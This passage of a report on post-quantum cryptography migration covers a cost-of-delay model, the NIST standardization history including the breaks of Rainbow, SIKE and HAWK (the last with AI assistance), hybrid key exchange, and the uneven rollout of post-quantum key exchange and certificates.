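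### The price of another year

*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026), an October draft by an independent researcher, tries to put both kinds of risk on one list by measuring each in dollars lost per year of delay. Ordinary theft is the simpler kind. If losing the data would cost $V$ dollars and thieves succeed at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the cost of delay is $\lambda V$. With a million dollars' worth of data and a 1% yearly risk, delay costs $10,000 a year.

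The quantum half is

$$r \cdot h \cdot I(\kappa, L).$$

Here $r$ is the value of the new data that the organization sends each year. Only new data counts, because another year's delay adds one more year of exposed traffic and does nothing to the traffic already in an archive. The share of it that an attacker can record is $h$. $L$ is the confidentiality lifetime, Mosca's $x$. The last factor, $I$, is roughly the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken it:

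$$I(\kappa, L) = \int_0^L f(t)\, e^{-\kappa t}\, dt.$$

The function $f(t)$ describes how likely the machine is to arrive at each moment $t$ after the organization sends the data. The factor $e^{-\kappa t}$ gives less weight to later arrivals. Its rate $\kappa$ is the sum of the theft rate $\lambda$, because the data is more likely to have been stolen already as time passes, and a discount rate, which makes distant losses count for less. The integral adds up the weighted chances over the data's lifetime. A 3% discount rate has exactly the same effect on the quantum term as raising the theft rate by 3 percentage points.

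Shaw gets $f$ from an arrival curve, the probability that a machine exists by year $t$:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\alpha)^{\beta}}.$$

Two points are enough to determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A survey of 26 experts gave a range of odds that the machine would exist within 10 years and another range for 15 years. Shaw drew an early curve through the upper ends of these ranges and a late curve through the lower ends. The odds reach 50% at about 10 years on the early curve and about 15 years on the late one.

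These curves give a probability for each of the two earlier cases instead of a yes or no. For a message that the company sends today with a three-year lifetime, the chance that a quantum computer arrives within that lifetime is 11% on the early curve and 3% on the late one. For the hospital's 25-year record, the chances are 92% and 85%. The hospital's figures are less reliable because the survey points stop at 15 years and the formula extrapolates from there. The formula also excludes the possibility that nobody ever builds a quantum computer.

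Those percentages leave out ordinary theft. If hackers steal the hospital's records about once every five years (a rate of 0.2 a year), the 92% drops to 22%, because the records have usually been stolen before the quantum computer arrives. Statisticians call these competing risks. Calculating them separately and adding the results would count the loss of some records twice.

For each kind of data, there is a theft rate, $\lambda^*$, at which quantum attacks and ordinary theft cause equal expected losses. Quantum risk is the larger of the two only below this rate. The rate doesn't depend on the data's value, because that value multiplies both losses. Quantum risk therefore dominates for data that ordinary thieves rarely reach, that must stay secret for a long time, and that crosses a network where someone can record it.

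### An identity system, a bank and a clinic

Shaw tried the method on the published designs of four open-source systems: MOSIP, a platform for national identity schemes; Apache Fineract, which runs the core accounts of banks; OpenMRS, which manages medical records; and a demonstration web shop. The table uses the early curve and shows the main asset in each of the first three.

| System and asset | Ordinary theft, per year | Quantum loss, per year | Change in priority |
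|---|---|---|---|
| MOSIP, registration packets | $10,000 | $800,700 | Sixth to first |
| OpenMRS, off-site backups | $100,000 | $431,600 | Eighth to fourth |
| Apache Fineract, off-site backups | $100,000 | $232,300 | None |

Registration packets are the files that enrollment centers send in when they register people. Shaw assumed that they cross a network under RSA-based encryption, are new every year and must stay secret for 50 years. These assumptions correspond to about $1 million of new data a year, 90% of it recordable, and an 89% chance that the quantum computer arrives before a thief. With those inputs, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.2 a year, some twenty times the theft rate that Shaw assumed, so the quantum risk far outweighs the risk of theft.

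In the banking system, which keeps records for 5 to 15 years, the quantum term more than tripled the cost of delay for backups. But when Shaw compared the nine assets in pairs, none of the 36 pairs changed order, so a bank with those inputs would do the same jobs in the same order with or without the quantum term.

Shaw based all the assumed inputs on public documentation, with a language model's help, and no operator of these systems supplied data. No outcome data validate the scores, and none can exist for quantum losses until there is a quantum computer capable of causing them. The main result is also somewhat fragile. An earlier draft overstated the loss from the packets about tenfold. The packets still ranked first after the correction, but the database of personal details overtakes them at a discount rate of 5% or more.

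Shaw varied the inputs 4,000 times to see how much such choices matter. The packets ranked in the top two in 55% of the runs, but never when the list was based on ordinary theft alone. Shaw also compared how much quantum risk changed the ranking with how much it would change if two analysts chose slightly different inputs. Quantum risk had the larger effect on the identity system, but the analysts' differences had the larger effect on the other three.

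The machine's arrival date, $z$, is the number people argue over most, but it explained only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the quantum cost for the main asset in each system. The value of the data and the share of it that is new each year explained 73–91%. This is because long-lived secrets will probably still be sensitive whenever the machine arrives. A 30-year secret has a 96% chance of still being sensitive then on the early curve and a 93% chance on the late one.

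Part of this result comes from the ranges Shaw chose. In the 4,000 runs, the share of new data could be three times higher or lower, while the median arrival date moved only between about 10 and 15 years. The date also matters much more for short-lived data, as the company's 11% and 3% show, and it can decide the order when two priorities are close. In the medical system, the backups outrank the link between the application and its database if the median arrival date is before about 2039. With a later date, the link comes first unless the discount rate is close to zero.

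Organizations that must keep secrets for decades would do better to spend less effort predicting when a capable quantum computer will arrive and more on finding out what data they send and how much that data is worth. The calculation also gives some support to keeping PQC migration and ordinary security fixes on one list. In Shaw's simulation of the identity system, clearing all the ordinary fixes before starting on PQC cost $23.3 million, compared with $10.8 million for first doing the work that was most expensive to delay. Those figures use the model's own definition of loss, so they can't show that a real organization would save as much.

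Shaw's method avoids relying on a single guess but doesn't account for the work an attacker must do. It assumes every recorded file becomes readable the day the first quantum computer exists, although a real machine would have to break the keys one at a time. Each elliptic-curve key could take minutes on fast hardware, according to a Google estimate that Valsorda describes, and longer on slower designs. The assumption is reasonable for registration packets if many share one RSA public key, because a single computation would then open them all. It overstates the loss for ordinary web traffic, probably by a lot, because each session has its own key.

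## How the replacement standards were chosen and tested

Mosca's migration time, $y$, starts only when there is a trustworthy replacement. Such replacements were ready almost thirty years after Shor's first result, and NIST spent nearly eight of those years running a public competition to find them and writing the standards.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1994 | Shor presents the algorithm |
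| December 2016 | NIST calls for candidates |
| December 2017 | The first round opens with 69 candidates |
| January 2019 | 26 candidates remain |
| July 2020 | 15 remain, 7 of them finalists |
| July 2022 | NIST picks 4 to standardize and keeps studying 4 others |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| March 2025 | NIST picks HQC as a backup for key establishment |

The main winners, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on a version of a problem called learning with errors. The computer scientist Oded Regev introduced it in 2005, halfway through the 22 years before NIST's call. The task is to solve a long list of linear equations in which every answer is slightly off. School algebra solves the list if the answers are exact, but nobody knows a fast method when they contain small errors and there are hundreds of unknowns.

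Nobody can prove that such a problem is hard, so NIST relied on people trying to break the candidates. Each team published a full design with code and a claimed level of strength, and others, including rival teams, attacked it. Between rounds, NIST dropped the weaker candidates and let the remaining teams repair theirs. The main evidence for a scheme is therefore that skilled people have tried for years to break it and failed. NIST still works this way. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked outsiders on the agency's behalf to attack the current candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

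The three standards of August 2024 are Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) 203, 204 and 205. FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, and FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, formerly Dilithium. FIPS 205 defines SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that depends only on hash functions. Cryptographers trust hash functions more than lattices, but the smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest signature from the lattice-based ML-DSA. NIST left a fourth winner, the lattice signature Falcon, for a later standard.

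After choosing Kyber and Dilithium in July 2022, NIST also needed 25 months to draft the standards, collect comments and publish. In *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, it expected to finish the HQC standard in about two years. HQC hides its secrets with error-correcting codes, so an advance in attacking lattices would not necessarily affect it.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the strongest candidates failed in 2022. Neither attack needed a quantum computer.

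Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and signing a message means finding a solution. Solving the equations is very hard in general, but the signer knows a secret way to divide the unknowns into two groups so that the equations become linear once the first group is given random values. Rainbow does this in layers, which makes its keys and signatures smaller than those of Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), an older scheme that does it once.

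Attackers could exploit Rainbow's layers. In February 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which described an attack on Rainbow's lowest security level, supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128. Running on a laptop, the attack found the secret key from the public key in 53 hours on average. UOV, which doesn't have the layers, is still a candidate in a later NIST competition.

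SIKE was a key establishment method based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each party takes a secret walk from a public starting curve and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Finding the walk from those two curves alone still looks hard. But to reach a shared secret, both parties also had to publish where their walks sent certain points. In July 2022, less than four weeks after NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that these extra points reveal the secret walk. Their program broke the smallest parameter set in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in about 21 hours. A revised version of the paper reduced the time for the smallest set to about ten minutes.

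Moving early to the wrong scheme can be much worse than moving late. Suppose NIST had standardized SIKE and Rainbow in 2020 and a hospital had adopted them the next year. Anyone who had recorded its SIKE sessions could have read them in the summer of 2022 with one ordinary computer. Anyone could also have worked out a Rainbow signing key in a weekend and used it to sign fake software updates. If the hospital had done nothing, both attackers would still need a CRQC.

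Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real browser connections in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange. Breaking SIKE therefore did not let an attacker without a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) decrypt that traffic.

SIKE's history also shows that years of failed attacks are imperfect evidence of security. Its underlying method had been public since 2011, and the theorem Castryck and Decru used to break it dates from 1997, but very few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them. How long a scheme has survived is mostly useful as a rough measure of how many people with the right expertise have tried to break it.

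### HAWK

In 2022 NIST opened a second competition for signatures, partly because two of the three signature schemes it had chosen rely on lattices. As in the first competition, researchers have found attacks on candidates. In the month that NIST published the entries, Suhl (2023) reported in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* forging signatures for the candidate EHTv3 with about 122 core-hours. Le, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack*, broke every parameter set that the team behind another candidate, SNOVA, had updated for the second round. SNOVA still reached the third round, because a team can often answer an attack by choosing larger parameters.

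HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026. It was fast and its signatures were only 555 bytes, but NIST warned about its "relatively novel security assumptions", as quoted in a thread on the agency's mailing list, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

Those assumptions concern a grid with two descriptions. The secret key describes the grid with short vectors, and the public key describes the same grid in a scrambled form. An attacker who recovers a short description can sign as the owner. The usual way to do this is to search for the shortest vectors in large blocks of the grid, and the cost of one search grows roughly as

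$$2^{0.292\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of dimensions in the block. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, the designers calculated that an attacker would need $\beta = 452$, or about $2^{132}$ steps per search.

On 28 July 2026, Straznickas and Weis showed in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that 257 dimensions are enough, which reduces the work of a search to about $2^{75}$. Both work at Anthropic and used its model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK builds its grid from polynomials in a symbol ζ (zeta). Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power and leaves the even powers unchanged. With this symmetry, anyone can use the public key to compute a second grid with half as many dimensions, and its shortest vectors can be used to recover the secret key. Earlier attacks of this type had all used a different symmetry.

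Including repeated searches and other overhead, the estimated work to attack HAWK-512 fell from $2^{150}$ to at most $2^{108}$ basic operations, and for HAWK-1024 from $2^{288}$ to at most $2^{182}$. Straznickas and Weis could support these figures with a proof about the number of dimensions. Using the HAWK designers' looser method, they estimated about $2^{81}$ for HAWK-512, a much thinner margin. Neither estimate accounts for memory use. They did not try to break a HAWK-512 key, but they recovered two keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, in a few hours each on a 96-core server.

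### How much of the work the model did

According to Anthropic, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the company's prices for using the model. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it until both agreed it worked. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Anthropic called the work semi-autonomous. Straznickas and Weis described their part as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work".

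The HAWK team was more reserved about how much was new. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry would halve the problem, but they did not know of one. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent said only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close and a human reached similar results later the same week. Ducas thought choosing the right direction is the harder part of such research.

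So the model may well have saved only weeks, but its operator was new to the field, and many companies and most governments could afford it. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the researcher Hengyi Luo also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with little human guidance, to produce a weaker attack on HAWK by a different method.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists eight remaining candidates. Ducas said the scheme can still be made secure, but only at sizes too large to compete. The attack affected no deployed system because HAWK was only a candidate. Straznickas and Weis showed that their construction does not carry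 over to Falcon, and it does not affect ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

### Whether AI can shorten the testing

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review before a model found the flaw in 60 hours. If models can do this routinely, NIST might get several years' worth of attacks in a few months. Willison (2026) reproduced a comment in which the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that, with so many candidates still under review, this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis".

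AI can also expose false alarms. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's if four unproven assumptions had held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes trying to build the attack with two commercial models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. It worked on 17 of 2,467 tries at a toy size of 8 and on none of 51 at size 16. One of the four assumptions turned out to be false. Saarinen published the refutation ten days after the original claim.

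It is harder to gain confidence in a cipher from an AI model's failure to break it. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Mythos Preview to attack AES, it returned messages saying there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. They prompted it to keep looking for new ideas, and within days it had improved on the best attack against a shortened version of AES. If they had stopped after the first reply, they would have recorded a failed attack that meant almost nothing. A failed attempt by an AI is useful evidence only if others know which model made it, how long it ran and what it tried.

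Checking an attack can also be slow. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because it was easy to test whether the recovered keys sign messages correctly. The AES attack needs far too much computation to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a result that the model had found in a week.

Finding attacks faster would also not shorten the rest of the schedule. ML-KEM took about two more years to standardize after NIST chose it. Mattsson (2026), in *High-level comments on additional signature schemes*, expected no final standards from the signature competition until around 2030. AI might speed up the drafting too, but governments and companies would still want time to comment on rules they will have to follow for decades.

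### Whether AI makes recent schemes less certain

The HAWK case can also be read as a sign that a scheme with only a few years of scrutiny may have flaws that models will soon find. The lattice results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 are stronger evidence for this than HAWK is, because they concern the mathematics of standards already in use.

The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ measures the size of the repeating structure in the lattice. Cryptographers had expected much faster, exponential growth. But the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA fixed $n$ at 256 and increase security by using more blocks of that size, so an advantage at very large $n$ doesn't help an attacker much. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which had seen the results in advance, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on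 Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. The best known attacks need vastly fewer. The group expected the method to improve soon and could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the real standards.

In the same results, Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the repeating structure, and CIRG took this as meaningful evidence that schemes built on those lattices are safe. Designers add the structure to make keys smaller and calculations faster. Rainbow's layers and HAWK's choice of polynomials were also meant to improve efficiency, and Ducas said of HAWK that "we went one step too far". Extra structure therefore seems a better warning sign than how new a scheme is.

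Long use doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is secure either. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These discoveries prompted the NSA's call for a faster migration and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), one cryptographer inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are at risk, while the security company Bitsight read the same advice as a checklist for taking inventory.

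AI has probably made the security of both the old and the new methods somewhat less certain, and nobody outside a few organizations knows by how much. That is a reason not to rely on either one alone.

### Hybrids and agility

A hybrid key exchange combines two methods in the same handshake. The version most browsers now use combines an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519 with an ML-KEM exchange. Each produces a 32-byte secret, and the two machines join the secrets and hash the result to get the session keys. An attacker who knows only one secret is still missing the other 256 bits. The hybrid exchange adds about 2.3 kilobytes of data to each connection, nearly all of it from ML-KEM.

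If each half of a hybrid had a one in ten chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, both would fail one time in a hundred. The real benefit could be smaller, since a single model might find flaws in both. Hybrids also protect against mistakes in new software, which are more common than mathematical breaks. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), objected to plans to drop the older half as "throwing away a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation". People who prefer ML-KEM alone reply that a hybrid is more complicated and that somebody will eventually have to remove the old half.

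An attacker who records a hybrid session today and waits for a CRQC will then need to break only ML-KEM, so the hospital with 25-year records still relies mostly on lattices. Pairing ML-KEM with HQC would address this, because they rest on different mathematics and neither has a known practical quantum attack. CIRG recommended hybrids of this general kind and urged NIST to standardize more varied schemes, even if they are less efficient.

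A hybrid signature scheme sends two signatures and has the recipient check both, which adds a lot of data when one of them is already large. The ability to switch algorithms matters more for signatures. A browser maker that had adopted HAWK could have replaced it in an update, but a satellite or industrial controller with a HAWK key built into its hardware might have been impossible to fix.

Swapping algorithms has its own risks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through the new attack. The ability to switch algorithms quickly is most useful to an organization that has practiced the switch before it needs it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that most organizations would need years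 to change a cryptographic parameter everywhere they use it, and that some hardware already in use could never be changed.

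## What has been upgraded and what has not

In early December 2026, 73% of people's connections to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key exchange, but all of those connections still relied on an older kind of signature to prove the website's identity. NIST published post-quantum standards for both key exchange and signatures on the same day in August 2024, so the gap comes from the steps that follow standardization.

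### From a standard to a working defense

A standard only describes an algorithm. Before ML-KEM or ML-DSA can protect a hospital's records, the upgrade has to go through about ten steps, and a different group controls almost every one.

| Link | Who controls it | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | NIST and its counterparts abroad | Years of public attacks on the candidates |
| Protocol | The Internet Engineering Task Force | A stable draft of the standard |
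| Software library | Projects such as OpenSSL, and large technology companies | An agreed message format |
| Validated module | NIST and independent test laboratories | A finished library or device |
| Hardware | Makers of chips and security devices | The standard, and often a new product generation |
| Certificates | Certificate authorities, and the browser makers who decide which ones to trust | Protocols and hardware |
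| Product | Software and equipment vendors | Libraries, and validation if governments are customers |
| Purchase | The customer's budget holders | A product on sale |
| Installation | The customer's technicians | A list of what needs replacing |
| Switching off the old method | Whoever runs both ends | The slowest machine that still needs it |

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, person or machine. The organizations that sign certificates, called certificate authorities, keep their private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that make signatures without releasing the key.

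If the hospital wants to replace the signatures on its internal network, its certificate authority needs an HSM that can sign with ML-DSA. If the hospital belongs to the government, that device also needs official validation. The servers then need software that can send the new certificates, and every scanner, printer and infusion pump that connects to the servers needs software that can check those certificates. The technicians can turn off the old signatures only when none of these machines depends on them, which may mean waiting for the hospital to replace the oldest one.

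Validation matters most to sellers with government customers. NIST tests implementations of algorithms in one program and whole modules in another, and uses both to guide what federal agencies buy (Regenscheid, 2026). Hybrids made validation harder because half of a hybrid may be a method that NIST hasn't approved. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST's final transition report, published in October 2026, confirms a way to validate hybrid key exchange. Browsers had started using hybrid key exchange more than two years earlier.

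Bouke calls an inventory of existing cryptography a prerequisite for any transition, because cryptography is embedded in so many places, and adds that protocols, libraries and HSMs need updating in a coordinated sequence. Even specialists find the search hard. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal AI tool the company is building to find the cryptography in its own code and trace what depends on it.

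Many countries control little of their own migration to post-quantum cryptography. Bouke rated 57 countries and other actors on whether they could design, build or test it themselves, and classed 25 as dependent. Dependent countries can order their agencies to migrate, but they have to wait for foreign vendors and foreign-made hardware security modules (HSMs). Suppliers may have to build more than one version of a product, since Germany and France set their own rules on hybrid schemes and China is developing separate algorithms.

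### Key exchange on the web

The fast part of the migration skipped several of these links. Cloudflare answers visitors on behalf of the websites that hire it, and fetches pages from the websites' own servers when it needs them. According to Cloudflare (2026), it began preparing in 2019 and turned on post-quantum encryption for every site it serves in 2022. It used a draft of the algorithm because the standard was still almost two years away.

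For more than a year this had little effect, because two machines can use a new key exchange only if both support it, and most browsers did not. In early 2024 the new method protected nearly 2% of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare.

Browser makers then turned on post-quantum key exchange. Quartz dates the change in Google's Chrome to April 2024. The share of traffic using it had reached 29% by the start of 2025, according to InfoQ (2025), and PPC Land puts it at 52% of TLS 1.3 traffic by that November. Cloudflare reported over 65% of human traffic in April 2026, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives 73% for December.

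These figures don't all count exactly the same traffic, but growth seems to be slowing. The share rose by about 23 percentage points in the first ten months of 2025, by 13 in the next five months and by 8 in the eight months after that. The people who haven't upgraded are probably using old phones and computers that no longer receive updates.

This was quick partly because a few companies make nearly all the browsers people use, and browsers update themselves, so hundreds of millions of people changed their encryption without knowing it. Google also makes Android and runs a large cloud service, so it can often upgrade both ends of a connection. Apple and the messaging app Signal control both ends of their messaging services too. Signal added a post-quantum protocol in September 2023, nearly a year before the standard was final, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that Apple has also added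 one to iMessage.

The old and new key-exchange methods can also coexist. A browser's opening message lists the methods it supports, and a server that doesn't support ML-KEM ignores that entry and picks an older one. Upgraded browsers can therefore still reach older sites, and browser makers and site operators don't have to agree on a switchover date. Each connection that uses the new method is protected immediately, even if others have not upgraded.

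Using a draft was risky because NIST changed the algorithm slightly before publishing it, and the draft and final versions do not work together. Google could fix this with another automatic update, and Chrome moved to the final ML-KEM in version 131, about three months after NIST published it. Anyone who had built the draft into a chip would have had to make new chips.

### What the 73% measures

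Cloudflare supports the new method on every site it serves, so its figure measures how many visitors have a modern browser. It is much less informative about the world's servers.

It also leaves out automated traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare data on all requests, including those from bots, and reports that the post-quantum share rose from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later. Bots made 35% of the requests. If about 70% of human requests were post-quantum in that quarter, as Cloudflare's September figure for browsers suggests, then only about a third of bot requests were. Bots use whatever software library their owners installed, and the owners have to update it themselves.

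The visitor's connection also covers only part of the route. Cloudflare opens a separate connection when it fetches a page from the website's own server, called the origin server, and someone who records that connection gets much the same information. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 about 15% of customers' origin servers supported the hybrid exchange, while about 70% of browser traffic was using it.

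The first figure counts requests, so busy sites have more weight, while the second counts every server once. Together they can't show whether most visits lost their protection halfway. Suppose there are two sites with one server each, and the busier site gets 90% of requests. If only one server supports the new method, 50% of servers are ready, but the share of visits that could be protected on the second leg is up to 90% if that server belongs to the busier site and up to 10% if it belongs to the other.

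Cloudflare's customers could therefore be doing better than 15% suggests, if the busy sites upgraded first. Still, the contrast with browsers is large, which makes sense because each origin server has an owner who has to update the software. Until recently, site owners also had no easy way to tell which of their connections had post-quantum protection. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) announced that the company had added this information to the traffic records visible to customers.

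Servers inside company networks are harder still to upgrade. Engineers have defined post-quantum key exchange for TLS 1.3 but not for TLS 1.2, so an old payroll system that uses TLS 1.2 has to move to TLS 1.3 first. The public web has almost finished that move, but nobody keeps a central count for private networks. Some of their equipment also can't handle the larger messages of post-quantum key exchange. When Chrome switched on the hybrid exchange in 2024, its opening message no longer fitted in a single packet, and some firewalls and servers dropped the connection.

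### Why signatures and certificates lag

Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes two migrations, one for key agreement, which it calls fairly easy, and one for signatures and certificates, which it expects to be much harder and slower.

Signatures are hard to upgrade partly because the post-quantum versions are much larger. When a browser opens a secure site, it typically receives about five signatures and two public keys. One signature comes from the server, and the others vouch for the server's certificate, the authority that issued it and the certificate's presence in public logs. With a standard elliptic curve, these signatures and keys take up about 450 bytes. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, each signature is 2,420 bytes and each public key is 1,312, so the total is about 14,700 bytes. That is around six times what the hybrid key exchange adds,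 and the server sends it on every new connection.

Engineers at Cloudflare, Google and elsewhere have a way to avoid most of this, called Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate authority puts a large batch of certificates in a log, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. The authority signs only that value, and browsers can download the signed value ahead of time and reuse it.

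A website then only has to prove that its own certificate is in the batch, which it does by sending the neighboring hash at each level so the browser can recompute the final value. A batch of about a million certificates has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The server still sends one ordinary signature and one public key, which brings the total to about 4,400 bytes instead of 14,700. A browser that hasn't downloaded the signed value needs a larger certificate that includes the large signatures, so the saving depends on how well browsers support the scheme.

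Browsers and operating systems must also accept a new kind of certificate. They come with a list of the certificate authorities they trust, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide who is on theirs. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has applied to four of these programs, and *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates* (Rijo, 2026) names the same four companies. Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome and aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027, but GeekRadar points out that getting browsers to accept them is a separate milestone.

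The biggest difference between signatures and key exchange is when an upgrade starts to help. A site that upgrades its key exchange benefits immediately, but a post-quantum certificate gives a site almost no protection while browsers still accept old certificates for it, because someone with a CRQC can forge one. A bank that upgrades in 2027 gets little from it until browsers refuse old certificates for everyone, or have a reliable way to know that the bank has upgraded and refuse them for that bank. Each site therefore has a good reason to let others go first.

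The system that looks up website addresses has the same problem. DNSSEC uses signatures to let a computer check that the address it received for a website is genuine. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* announced that the company's public lookup service can now check ML-DSA signatures, and mentions the risk of downgrades, in which an attacker steers a computer back to the older method. The check protects a domain only once its owner and the operators of the levels above it, such as ".com" and the root, sign with ML-DSA. An ML-DSA signature is also about twice as large as the whole answer that operators normally try to fit into a packet.

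### Hardware and old devices

HSMs matter more than their number suggests, because a certificate authority can't issue a post-quantum certificate until the device that holds its keys can sign one. Modules with post-quantum support are now on the market. PKI Consortium's *PQC Capabilities Matrix (PQCCM)* lists some from Thales and Utimaco that support some, but not all, of the post-quantum algorithms. An owner still has to buy or update the device, wait for validation if a regulator requires it, create new keys under audit and get other people's machines to trust them.

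Smaller devices are more of a problem. According to Cloudflare's 2025 overview, fifty years of success have put cryptography into everything from dishwashers to pacemakers and satellites. Cloudflare expects most upgrades to fit into the normal life of a product, followed by a long tail of difficult and costly ones. People eventually replace their dishwashers, but an electricity company that installed controllers to last 25 years will not want to replace them after eight, and the maker may have stopped updating them or gone out of business.

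In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg suggests that industries with equipment that is hard to upgrade send its traffic through quantum-safe tunnels. For example, a gateway at the edge of a factory can wrap everything the old controllers send in a post-quantum connection to another gateway at headquarters. This works well against harvesting over long distances, because an eavesdropper on the line between the gateways would record only data with post-quantum encryption. It does little against forgery, because the controllers would still accept an update with a forged signature from anyone who gets inside. The traffic between each controller and its gateway also remains unchanged.

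### How ready organizations are

Two surveys of the US market also found that post-quantum key exchange is further along than post-quantum signatures. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, reported in October 2026 on what post-quantum products can do. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) summarizes its finding as key exchange shipping and signatures lagging. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also listed the types of product in which post-quantum methods are widely available. According to PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC*, these are browsers and web servers, cloud services, chat and messaging software, and disk encryption. Even these products often don't yet use post-quantum methods for all their signatures. PQShield sells post-quantum products, but its summary fits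 what Cloudflare and MITRE found.

Several steps remain between a product going on sale and its use, and most organizations surveyed in 2025 had barely started. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 2,600 professionals that year, Quartz reports. Of these, 62% worried that quantum computers would break today's encryption, but only 5% said their organization treated this as a high priority, and 5% said it had a defined strategy. Another 41% said their organization had no plans to address quantum computing, and 37% said it had not discussed the subject. In a May 2025 survey by DigiCert, a certificate authority, 69% of organizations recognized the risk and 5% had deployed quantum-safe encryption.

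ISACA's sample is large enough that the sampling error on the 5% is less than a point, but people who answer such polls are not a random sample, and DigiCert sells the upgrades it was asking about. Both polls are also more than a year old, and several large companies have since brought their plans forward, so the figures are probably too low for today. Banks and telecom companies were already well ahead, with 45% to 47% of respondents there telling the Capgemini Research Institute that they had budgeted and planned for the near term.

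In surveys, 5% of organizations reported having deployed post-quantum cryptography, yet it protected about half of human traffic to Cloudflare by the end of the same year. Both figures can be true because Cloudflare made the upgrade for its customers. A small shop whose website sits behind Cloudflare got post-quantum key exchange in 2022, but its owner would reasonably tell a pollster that the shop had done nothing. The surveys mostly describe the work that organizations must do themselves.

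A study in the journal *Computers*, which Quartz cites, estimated that this work would take small companies five to seven years, medium-sized ones eight to twelve, and large ones twelve to fifteen or more. A large company that started in 2026 would finish between 2038 and 2041 or later. These are only estimates, since no large company has finished yet.

### SHA-1 as a test of the 10-to-20-year figure

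The retirement of SHA-1 is a good test of the range Moody and colleagues at NIST gave for past migrations, because it also involved certificates.

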